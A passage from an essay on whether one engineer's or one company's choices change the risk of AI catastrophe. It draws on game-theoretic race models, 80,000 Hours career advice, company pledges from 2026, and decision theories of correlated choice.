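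But speeding up one part of a process makes the slower parts more important. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, there is so much new code that human review has become a bottleneck. If progress came to depend as strongly on 500 people who choose the experiments and check the results as it once did on all 5,000, each of the 500 would have ten times the original effect, or 12 in a million, and the other 4,500 would have almost none.

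People still seem to be better at some of these choices. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. For 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

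An ordinary engineer's share is therefore probably falling, while a smaller group who direct and check the AI's work may be gaining influence. That group could lose its influence if models learn to choose experiments well. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything works, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters", but that on days when everything breaks, they realise they no longer understand what they have been doing. Someone who could have explained what went wrong on one of those days might have had a considerable effect.

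### When the work both helps and harms

The worked estimate assumes that capability work raises the risk and safety work lowers it, but one piece of work can do both. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Researchers consider this a safety technique because it makes models easier to control. It also made models far more useful, and 80,000 Hours says it arguably sped up the whole field.

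Even a small acceleration in AI progress could cancel a safety researcher's contribution. If losing a year of preparation adds 2 percentage points of risk, bringing the dangerous system forward by about 21 hours would add the 49 microdooms that the researcher prevents. A safety method would then do more harm than good if it made AI products popular enough to speed up progress by a day. If a lost year added only 0.1 points, it would take an acceleration of about 18 days to cancel the researcher's contribution.

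Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argues that safety work at leading AI companies does more harm than good. Methods for inspecting and controlling models help companies sell them, and research on dangerous abilities can give other people ideas for building them. Managers can move safety staff to commercial projects. A visible safety team also makes a company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers and influence politicians. Ellen doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects, so the argument shows how safety work could backfire but not that it usually does.

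One reader replied that a safety-minded person should probably take even a job advancing AI capabilities, because someone less concerned would otherwise do the same work. Such a person could influence colleagues and report dangers that the safety team never sees. Managers may also find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than a safety specialist, who is expected to worry.

A small chance of influencing a decision could outweigh the effect of an engineer's ordinary work. Suppose a company is considering a precaution that would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, or 1,000 in a million. An engineer whose ordinary work adds 1.2 in a million to that probability would need only about a 1 in 800 chance of getting the company to adopt the precaution to offset her work. However, her chance of success would have to exceed her replacement's by that amount. She could also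 influence colleagues in the wrong direction, since she might gradually adopt the views of the people around her and help to argue against the precaution. 80,000 Hours advises people not to make influencing a company's culture a big part of their reason for joining.

Capability work can help safety researchers too, since they use the same models and tools. But Raj reports that only about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one sample week in July went to safety. Anthropic cautions that this isn't a good measure of effort, since safety research may need less computing power than training large models. Still, an engineer who speeds up all of the company's research can't assume that safety benefits as much as capabilities.

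### Career advice

80,000 Hours has become more cautious about jobs at AI companies. In 2023 it thought that advancing AI capabilities was "probably harmful" overall, but that many such jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do some good. Koehler (2024) explains in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that events over the following year made the charity more concerned. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned, and several senior safety staff left the company, citing a lack of support.

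According to the updated advice, the great majority of jobs at these companies, including those in sales and human resources, speed up progress towards dangerous systems. The advice is to avoid these jobs unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leadership. It still includes some jobs in safety research, policy and information security among the best available for reducing the risk. It also distinguishes between kinds of capability work, since training larger models probably speeds up progress more than building applications with existing ones, although successful applications attract investment that pays for larger models.

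80,000 Hours now says the argument from replaceability "isn't that strong". High salaries and fast hiring suggest these companies can't find enough good people. This casts doubt on the worked estimate's assumption that others would do three-quarters of the engineer's work. If others did only a quarter, her effect would be 3.6 in a million instead of 1.2.

80,000 Hours' career-change page, *What should you do next?*, tells staff at leading AI companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gives examples of influence that had little to do with how much code anyone wrote. Some OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who had led governance work at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and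 co-wrote *AI 2027*, an influential forecast of how AI might develop.

Ellen objected that many people find jobs through the charity's job board without reading its warnings. The charity replied that it lists only jobs consistent with its published advice. Another commenter asked whether the charity's recommendations also improve the companies' reputation. The charity recommends that people who join stay in touch with friends and safety researchers outside the company. In 2023 it also suggested saving enough to live on for 6 to 12 months, so they can afford to leave if they decide the work is harmful.

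## Why do companies keep racing when each fears the same disaster?

A company can change the probability of a catastrophe far more than any one of its engineers can. The worked estimate for the hypothetical engineer assumed 5,000 people do comparable work and put her effect at about one in a million. Suppose a company that employs 1,000 of those people shuts down, and its rivals make up for three-quarters of the lost work. On the same assumptions, the dangerous system would arrive about three weeks later and the risk would fall by about 1,200 in a million, or 0.12 percentage points. If ten companies, including this one, could each cause the catastrophe on their own, closing it might lower the risk by several percentage points.

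The people who run a company can hardly say that its choices make no difference. A catastrophe would end their profits and perhaps their lives, which gives them a selfish reason to slow down. Game theorists have tried to work out when that reason is strong enough to make them do so.

### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or pace. If they make the same choice, they share the market and earn 50 each. If only one races, it earns 100 and the other earns 10. A disaster would leave both with nothing, so each company multiplies its profit by the chance of no disaster.

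Suppose the risk of disaster is 5% if neither company races, 25% if one does and 30% if both do. A disaster leaves both with nothing. Otherwise, each gains 50 if they make the same choice, but if only one races, it gains 100 and its rival gains 10. A company whose rival holds back can expect 47.5 by holding back (95% of 50) or 75 by racing (75% of 100). If its rival races, it can expect 7.5 by holding back (75% of 10) or 35 by racing (70% of 50). Racing is better for each company whatever its rival does, so both race and expect 35, although both could expect 47.5 if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

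Suppose racing were more dangerous, so that one racer brought the risk to 60% and a second raised it to 65%. A company whose rival paced would do better by pacing too, because it could expect only 40 by racing. If its rival raced, it could expect 4 by pacing and 17.5 by racing. There would be two stable outcomes, both companies racing and both pacing, because in each case neither company would gain by changing its choice alone. If a second racer raised the risk to 95% instead, a company whose rival raced could expect 4 by pacing and only 2.5 by racing. Each company would then do better by pacing whatever its rival did, so the only stable outcome would be for both to pace.

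| Risk if neither, one or both race | Both pace | Race alone | Pace alone | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 25%, 30% | 47.5 | 75 | 7.5 | 35 | Both race |
| 5%, 60%, 65% | 47.5 | 40 | 4 | 17.5 | Both race or both pace |
| 5%, 60%, 95% | 47.5 | 40 | 4 | 2.5 | Both pace |

Racing against a pacing rival doubles a company's profit, so it pays unless it cuts the chance of survival by more than half. Racing against a racing rival multiplies profit by five, so it pays unless it cuts the chance of survival by more than four-fifths. The total risk matters much less than the risk a company adds. Suppose disaster is 90% likely if neither company races, 91% if one does and 92% if both do. If its rival paces, a company's expected profit is 9 from racing and 5 from pacing. If its rival races, its expected profit is 4 from racing and 0.9 from pacing. Both companies would therefore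 race even though disaster is almost certain, because each adds only one percentage point to the risk.

The companies in this game care only about profit. When the risks are 5%, 60% and 65%, a company that paces while its rival races gives up 13.5 in expected profit and lowers the risk from 65% to 60%. If the disaster would kill 8 billion people, that reduction would save 400 million lives in expectation. The game predicts what a company will do if it ignores those lives, but it doesn't show that ignoring them is right.

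At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), begins from this exchange and interprets it as a sign that each company would slow down if its rivals did.

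The executives may sincerely want a joint slowdown, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also say they wanted one. When the risks are 5%, 25% and 30%, each company prefers pacing together to racing together, so it has reason to endorse a slowdown, but it would gain 27.5 by secretly breaking the agreement. Only an expected penalty larger than 27.5 would deter it. When the risks are 5%, 60% and 65%, no penalty is necessary, but a company must be more than 64% sure that its rival will pace before pacing becomes the better choice.

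### The first formal model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early mathematical model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

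The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, a team that trims its safety slightly gains a little chance of winning and makes its own victory a little more dangerous. It stops trimming when the gain and the loss are equal:

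safety = spread of capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

The safety level can't go above 1, which is complete safety. The spread is the range over which the teams' capabilities might vary. If the spread is 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams, the risk is 80%. If there are two teams and their enmity is 0.5, both choose complete safety. A wider spread also makes the race safer, because capability then decides the winner and a team gains little by reducing safety.

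Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. If the two bitter rivals can see each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. The stronger team always wins, but it must give up enough safety to discourage the weaker one from trying to overtake it. The closer the two teams are in capability, the more safety the stronger one must give up.

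Each team chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to the others afterwards. Later models allow a company to slow down, watch what its rival does and speed up again.

### Keeping pace with safety

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, imagine two companies that can change how fast they develop at any time. The frontier is the more advanced company's capability. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises steadily but more slowly than a company can develop at full speed. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both companies' profits can happen at any moment, and the risk stays the same or rises as the gap widens.

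Pacing means developing only as fast as the threshold rises. As an invented example, suppose a year of full-speed development raises a company's own profit by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and the threshold rises half as fast as a company can develop. Assume also that the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both companies race, each makes half a year more progress per year than if both pace. Each company's profit rises 10% from its own extra progress and falls 5% from its rival's, for a net gain of 5%. If racing brings a yearly disaster risk below 5%, both companies do better when they both race than when they both pace.

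But a company whose rival will race regardless suffers the 5% loss whatever it does. By slowing down it would give up the whole 10% gain, so slowing down pays only if it avoids a risk of more than 10% a year. This produces three regions:

| Yearly risk from racing | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing only |

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an idealised race, designed for an experiment, with boundaries at disaster risks of about 51.5% and 92%. The three ranges of risk they separate correspond to the three versions of the two-company game.

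Between 5% and 10%, both companies would prefer to pace, but neither can make that happen just by slowing down. A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing gains a short period of safety and loses its lead.

High risk doesn't guarantee pacing from every starting point either. The three regions apply only to companies that start level with each other and with the safety threshold. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, a pause would mean a long wait, during which existing systems would still be dangerous and profits would stop growing, so the leader may prefer to keep racing.

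Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If the threshold rose at 90% of full speed, the boundaries in the example would fall from 5% and 10% to 1% and 2%, because companies that pace would give up very little. But safety work that only makes racing less dangerous can make pacing harder to sustain. In the two-company game, precautions that cut the risks from 5%, 60% and 65% to 5%, 25% and 30% would remove any chance of stable pacing. The precautions would make companies safer if they would have raced anyway, but would raise the risk from 5% to 30% if they would otherwise have paced.

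### What rivals can see

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* by assuming that a company's progress becomes visible, and begins to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed delay. A company that breaks an agreement to pace development can then race unseen during the delay. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the company has a lead that the rival can't close.

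Suppose the companies in the example also discount future profits by 15% a year. If racing brings a yearly risk of 5.5%, the formula implies that pacing breaks down when progress stays hidden for more than about one year. At a risk of 7%, the limit is more than four and a half years. Above 10% there is no limit, because a company gains nothing by racing even if its rivals never find out. Secrecy therefore threatens pacing most when the companies only slightly prefer it to racing.

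A company may benefit from showing its rivals what it is building, because this makes them less likely to race out of suspicion. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, working inside the company, could provide this information before the company releases a model.

Their conclusion seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information made a race more dangerous. The results differ because of what companies learn and whether they can act on it. A team that learns its rival is close behind, and can choose its safety level only once, has a reason to cut corners on safety, while a company that can see its rival slow down has a reason to slow down too.

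*Racing to Ruin* assumes that a company that stops can never restart. Under that assumption, detecting a stop quickly can also backfire, because a company that expects to learn soon when the other stops may prefer to wait for the other to stop first. With moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can therefore make an immediate stop impossible to sustain, although very fast detection makes it possible again.

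Trust here means a company's belief that its rival is rational and isn't the type that will never stop. If trust is low enough, two companies that would both like to stop keep going until disaster strikes, because each is too unsure of the other to stop first.

### When shared danger drops out of the decision

David Tan describes a race in which fear of disaster has no restraining effect at all. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two rivals who could each deploy an artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do all human intellectual work. Suppose such a system would be worth 100 if it is safe, and there is a 50% chance that it is. A disaster would cost each rival 500, deployment costs 10, and whoever deploys first takes the whole prize:

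deploy first: 50% × 100 − 50% × 500 − 10 = −210

let the rival deploy: 50% × 0 − 50% × 500 = −250

Each rival rushes to deploy a system that it expects to leave it worse off, because deploying first means losing 210 instead of 250. If the disaster cost 1,000, a rival would lose 460 by deploying first and 500 otherwise. Deploying first would still be better by 40, because a costlier disaster increases both losses equally.

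Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, a rival would want to deploy first if the system was worth more than 20, but deployment would be worthwhile in itself only above 520. A worse disaster widens the region by raising the upper limit without changing the lower one.

On Tan's account, the AI race differs from nuclear deterrence because a company that waits is still exposed to a rival's mistake, whereas a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive.

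The argument depends on comparing "I deploy" with "my rival deploys". If neither deployed, both would get zero, which is better than −210, but Tan assumes that the race is under way and that somebody will finish it. Under this assumption, a formal version of "it's happening anyway", a company's choice can't change the probability of a disaster, so the size of the disaster can't affect its choice. The model does include safety research that makes deployment safer over time, but it compares leading with following at a single moment, which leaves out any safety that waiting might bring.

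Fear of disaster can even make a company hurry. Suppose a company thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. Letting the rival deploy would then be worth −300, and the advantage of deploying first would rise from 40 to 90. Tan calls the extra 50 a "saviour premium", which is larger the worse the disaster would be. Coxon similarly describes colleagues who believe that no one else will act responsibly. Two companies will both hurry if each believes it is the safer one, even though at least one of them is wrong.

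Tan's remedies change what the companies can win or lose. One is to share the prize, though with the numbers above, the rival that comes second would have to receive about 49% of it for the companies to wait as long as would be best for them jointly. Another is to make each company deposit money that it forfeits if it deploys a system without a safety certificate. The ideal deposit would be twice the cost of the disaster to each rival, which Tan admits nobody could pay when the disaster is global ruin. A smaller deposit would still discourage deployment somewhat.

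### When self-interest favours stopping

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a country's own interest. It models two states, not companies. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a victory won that way has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe. A state that pauses puts safety first, so if it eventually wins, it does so safely.

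Take two equally capable states in a race where the winner takes everything and neither is very uncertain about what winning requires. The formulas in the paper's appendix give these results for one of them:

| The other state | Chance of winning if it pauses | Chance of winning if it races | Risk of catastrophe if it pauses | Risk of catastrophe if it races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 50% | 82% | 0% | 12% |
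| Races | 18% | 50% | 12% | 15% |

Racing raises a state's chance of winning by 32 percentage points whether its rival pauses or races. But it adds 12 points to the risk of disaster if the rival pauses, and fewer than 3 if the rival races. A state is therefore much more willing to race when its rival is racing, even though the total risk is higher.

Its choice then depends on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. If the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, there are two stable outcomes, one where both race and one where both pause, and which one occurs depends on trust. Above 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other races. It doesn't seem eccentric to think extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning is good, and a leader who thinks so would have a selfish reason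 to stop alone.

If one state is well ahead, it may pause because it expects to win anyway, while its rival races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. The leader's caution then does little to restrain the rival.

Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are still limited but improving, and they cite polls, open letters and new government institutes as signs that people now see losing control of AI as worse than they used to. This evidence is weak. Someone who tells a pollster they are worried about extinction may think it has become more likely, not that it would be worse, and the model keeps the likelihood fixed at 15%. The worries of voters and researchers also don't show how a government weighs catastrophe against supremacy.

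Tan's model and Roussel and colleagues' model can both describe a winner-takes-all race, but they differ over whether holding back reduces the risk. In Tan's model it never does, because the rival deploys an equally dangerous system at the same time. In Roussel and colleagues' model it always does, by either 3 or 12 points, because a state that pauses might still win and would then win safely. Tan makes a similar point about an earlier model by RAND researchers, which also found that states could cooperate. That model covers the decision to start racing, while Tan's covers a race that has already begun.

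A company's restraint may matter at some times and not at others. If a rival will certainly deploy next month, holding back may achieve nothing. If several years remain and rivals watch one another closely, one company's restraint could affect both the risk and what its rivals do. A company therefore has to estimate how much difference its own choice would make, and executives who say the race is unstoppable are assuming the answer instead of estimating it.

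### How much one company's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the size of these effects for three competing laboratories. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, this period lasts 18 months if the laboratories race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule limiting the computing power all three devote to making AI more capable, it lasts 69 months and the risk is about 4%.

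Racing laboratories go faster than they would under the common rule for two reasons. First, a catastrophe would destroy the prospects of all three, but each counts only its own loss, a third of the total. Second, each hopes to win a larger share of the market by arriving first. Gan finds that removing the contest for market share would eliminate over 90% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, or 69% if the full-speed risk is 25%. These percentages depend on removing the contest before making each laboratory count the others' losses. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference in the first case and 44% in the second.

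If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. In the two-company game, the risk is 65% if both companies race, 60% if one does and 5% if neither does, so the first company to stop racing lowers the risk by 5 points and the second by 55. The first company's restraint therefore matters mainly if it leads the second to follow.

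Laboratories would also slow to the common pace if they all published their capabilities research immediately, because none could get ahead by hurrying. Gan accepts that real companies would publish late, keep some findings private and worry about foreign rivals.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are its judgements, not measurements. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the laboratories in the model would race at full speed. Any racing that selfishness and impatience couldn't explain therefore counted as a desire to win. If a real company's leaders raced because they underestimated the danger, that racing would also be counted as a desire to win.

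### What companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its precautions as its models become more powerful, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic made the change to avoid slowing development, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

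A profit-seeking company might well say it will pause only when it is far ahead. With a large lead, it can pause and still be ahead when it resumes. Without one, it risks ending up like the company in the two-company game that holds back alone and earns a tenth of what its racing rival does. But races are most dangerous when rivals are close together, according to Armstrong and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues. A company that sets this condition is therefore telling its rivals that it will keep going in the most dangerous races.

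In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 people had signed an open letter supporting an international effort to make pacing possible. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

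The essay proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Outside evaluators don't slow any company down by themselves, but they could reduce how long a company's progress stays hidden, and so make an agreement on pace easier to sustain.

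A company that drops a promise to pause alone and then calls for everyone to slow down together isn't necessarily being inconsistent. It might do both because it thinks restraint works only when rivals join in, or because it wants its rivals to slow down while it keeps racing. To tell which, outsiders would need to see what the company did once it had good evidence that its rivals had slowed.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, and promised safety controls and audits in four layers. Gan points out that the accord contains no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so each company gains as much from speeding up as before. The audits could still reduce the danger by improving safety work, but in Gan's model, even if every laboratory used a quarter of its computing power for safety,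 five times the assumed amount, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

### Do people really race for these reasons?

All these models assume that companies understand the danger and weigh it against their profits. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, doubt that this calculation explains most of the companies' behavior. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider an engineer who thinks everyone will probably die, believes their own actions hardly change the odds, and enjoys the money and status in the meantime. They see "a grain of truth" in this account but think people rely on this explanation too much.

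In June 2025 Musk said he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and decided he would rather be a participant than a spectator. His reasoning works only if one more competitor has little effect on the others. But in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, each additional team makes a disaster more likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares think other causes matter more. One is that people in the field have become used to extreme risks. Engineers generally design bridges to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years. Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation is at least 10,000 times as high. Yet he gave it in an interview as a reason for optimism, since it left a 75 to 90% chance that everything would go fine.

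Another cause is optimism about untested ideas. Inventors have often harmed themselves with their own work. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded, and Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with a product he insisted was safe. Such people thought they were safe, so they weren't knowingly accepting a danger to beat a rival.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some executives don't feel the belief they express, and can repeat the arguments that extinction is likely without imagining the deaths of people they know. Researchers now often say that if they don't build superintelligence, China will. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that people didn't give this reason when OpenAI began, and say that someone who dreaded superintelligence from either source would at least bring up a treaty.

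They acknowledge that much of this is guesswork about other people's minds, and the examples of a few unlucky inventors don't establish how common such self-deception is. They also wrote before Amodei, a leading executive, asked for international cooperation in his call for pacing. A company gives up little by asking, though, as long as nobody expects an agreement soon.

Their explanation implies that a company's choice depends on the risk its leaders act on, which may be lower than the one they state in public. The formal models leave out this difference. Suppose the leaders say there would be a 60% chance of disaster if only their company raced, but make decisions as though it were 25%. In the two-company game, they would keep racing even if they were certain that their rival had stopped.

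## If one person's choice changes nothing, is there another reason to refrain?

In the two-company game with risks of 5%, 25% and 30%, each company earns more by racing, whatever its rival does. But suppose the two chief executives are exact copies, in identical offices with identical information and no way to communicate. They will make the same choice, so either both companies pace and expect 47.5 each, or both race and expect 35 each.

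Philosophers disagree about what an executive in this position should do, even if she cares only about profit. Causal decision theorists judge a choice by what it would cause. Nothing she does will reach the other office, so she can't affect what her copy does. Racing earns her more whatever the copy does, so they conclude that she should race.

Evidential decision theorists judge a choice by what she can expect given that she has made it. If she paces, she can be sure that her copy is pacing too, so she can expect 47.5, compared with only 35 if she races. On this view, she should pace.

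Two executives who reason causally end up poorer than two who reason evidentially. Causal decision theorists reply that an executive who paced still gave up money, because her copy also paced and she would have got 75 by racing.

On the evidential view, pacing has the higher expected value if the rival makes the same choice as she does more than about 84% of the time, so the rival doesn't have to be a perfect copy.

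The formula for a person's marginal effect counts only what an act would cause. An evidential decision theorist can agree that the hypothetical engineer's marginal effect is one in a million and still think this figure leaves something out. Her decision may be a correlated choice, that is, evidence of how others who reason like her will choose.

### Superrational players

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* that players can rely on each other without being copies. If a problem has one rational answer, and all the players are rational and know this about each other, they will all reach that answer. Each player only has to find the answer that would be best if everybody gave it, which in a prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

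He tried the idea on 20 friends and acquaintances, who each made a single choice to cooperate with all 19 others or defect against them. In each pair, two cooperators earned $3 each, and two defectors earned $1 each. If only one defected, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each person would have made $57 if all 20 had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and made $43 each, while the six cooperators made $15 each. Intelligent people facing the same problem had not reached the same answer, and anyone who cooperated because they expected the others to reason the same way made less than they would have by defecting.

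Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, people should choose as if they were settling the result of a calculation, wherever that calculation takes place. If two people enter 68 + 57 on calculators of the same model, both calculators show 125. Neither display causes the other, but both depend on the same calculation. The executive and her copy are also doing the same calculation, so the theory implies that she should pace.

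Functional and evidential decision theorists agree about the copy, but they can disagree when a choice is evidence of something that doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning. *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) illustrates the difference with an experiment in which 38 students put a forearm in cold water, exercised, and then put it in the water again. Some students were told that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others were told the opposite. The students' tolerance changed in the direction they had been told was a sign of a long life.

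Enduring cold water for a few more seconds doesn't lengthen anyone's life. A functional decision theorist wouldn't hold on longer, because a student's life expectancy doesn't come from the same reasoning as the decision to keep an arm in the water. On a simple version of evidential decision theory, the student should hold on, because doing so would be evidence of a longer life. More careful evidential decision theorists reply that it stops being evidence once the student knows why they are holding on.

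### Voting as a sign of how others will vote

In their other experiment, Quattrone and Tversky gave 315 students one of two theories about who decides elections. In the first, the result depends on how many of each party's supporters turn out, and in the second, it depends on voters who belong to neither party. A student's own vote had the same causal effect under both, but only under the first could party supporters treat their decision to vote as a sign that like-minded people would vote too. More students said they would vote after reading the first theory.

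Quattrone and Tversky called this the voter's illusion. Voters are wrong if they believe that their decision makes other people turn out, but they aren't necessarily wrong to treat it as evidence of what others will do, since people with similar views and reasons may well make similar decisions. The experiment measured what students said they would do in an imaginary election, so it shows that people are drawn to this kind of reasoning, but not whether the reasoning is sound.

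*Thinking through uncertainty* (Shafir and Tversky, 1992) reports a similar pattern in the prisoner's dilemma. Many players competed when they knew what the other player had done, whether that was competing or cooperating, but cooperated when they didn't know. This breaks the sure-thing principle, the rule that someone who would do the same thing whichever way a question turns out should do it without waiting for the answer.

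Shafir and Tversky discussed "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something they know they can't. An evidential decision theorist would find the players' behaviour less odd, because a player's own choice is evidence about the other player's choice only while the other player's choice is unknown.

### How much a correlated choice is worth

Suppose the engineer and 1,000 of her colleagues would each lower the probability of catastrophe by one in a million by resigning, and that these effects add up. If all 1,000 colleagues were certain to make the same choice as she did, her resignation would accompany a total fall of 1,001 in a million, or about 0.1 percentage points.

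No group of 1,000 people is that much alike. What matters is how much more likely each colleague is to resign if she resigns than if she stays:

value of the policy = her own effect + (number of colleagues × rise in each one's chance of resigning × effect of each resignation)

| Rise in each colleague's chance of resigning | Expected extra resignations | Fall in the probability, per million | Expected deaths avoided |
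|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1 | 2 | 16,000 |
| 5 percentage points | 50 | 51 | 408,000 |
| 100 percentage points | 1,000 | 1,001 | 8 million |

Even a weak correlation can therefore matter more than what she causes directly. If each colleague's chance of resigning rises from 10% to 15%, the correlation matters 50 times as much as her own effect.

The correlation has to exclude colleagues who resign because they hear that she did. If her departure persuades five people to follow her, she has caused their departures, and they already count in her marginal effect. If her choice is correlated with her colleagues' choices, it is evidence of what they will do even if none of them learns what she decided.

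The rise may also be smaller than it looks, because she already knows a good deal about her own state of mind before she decides. She may know that Coxon's posts troubled her and that she would find it hard to give up the salary. If her colleagues feel the same, her decision may add very little to what she can already infer about them from these feelings.

Correlation multiplies harm as well as benefit. In the earlier example of a careless replacement, the engineer would raise the risk by 3 in a million by leaving. If 1,000 people like her left for the same reason and had careless replacements, they would raise it by about 3,000 in a million. This is a real possibility, because the people who reason like her are likely to be the company's other worried engineers.

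### Rivals who will race regardless

In a footnote to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith considers whether correlated choice gives Anthropic a reason to shut down. If the AI race is like a prisoner's dilemma, perhaps Anthropic should follow the policy it would want every company to follow. Carlsmith rejects this argument because the stated beliefs and intentions of some current and potential developers suggest they would charge ahead whatever anyone else did. Their choices aren't correlated with Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't treat its own restraint as a sign that they will hold back. Some decision theorists, he notes, might ask what those rivals would choose if they had better views, but he finds this less natural.

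He is right that correlation can't turn one company's restraint into everyone's, but some rivals may reason as Anthropic does. In the example of the ten developers who each have an independent 10% risk of causing the catastrophe, the total risk falls from 65.1% to 61.3% if one stops alone. If two others reason alike and stop as well, while the remaining seven keep racing, it falls to 52.2%. The risk is still high, but the correlation among the three who stop lowers it by about 9 points more than one developer stopping alone would.

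It is also hard to tell which rivals would race regardless. When Musk said that "it's happening whether I do it or not", the reason he gave depended on what he expected others to do. Someone who reasons that way might not race if others stopped. Whether someone's choice is correlated with Anthropic's depends on how they actually decide, which may differ from how they describe it in public.

Carlsmith's objection has less force among colleagues in one company. They passed through the same hiring process, have read many of the same arguments, and face the same choice between a high salary and an uncertain benefit to the world. Their effects also roughly add up, so those who would stay regardless don't cancel the effect of those who resign. If only 200 of the 1,000 colleagues reason like the engineer, their resignations would have roughly 200 times the effect of hers alone.

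But people who work together and fear AI don't necessarily reason alike. Coxon and Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone, yet one resigned and the other stayed. Colleagues who stay for the money, for the medical benefits of AI or to work on safety aren't relying on the thought that they make no difference, so the engineer learns little about them from how she responds to that thought.

Carlsmith also raises correlated choice when discussing individual careers. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he notes that a more sophisticated consequentialist might consider such correlations, or might follow a policy they would have chosen when they knew less about their own position. He doesn't work out what either would imply, and reports only a "reasonably strong intuition" that at least some people he knows are right to work at AI companies.

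Choosing a policy in advance would be uncomfortable for some of those people. Suppose someone had to choose a rule before learning which company would offer them a job. A sensible-sounding rule such as "Join if you believe your company is the responsible one" could send careful people to speed up every company in the race, because employees of rival companies can all believe this about their own.

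### Belonging to a set of acts

Correlated choice is an attempt to attach a larger consequence to a person's decision. Moral philosophers have also looked for reasons to refrain that would apply even if the decision had no effect.

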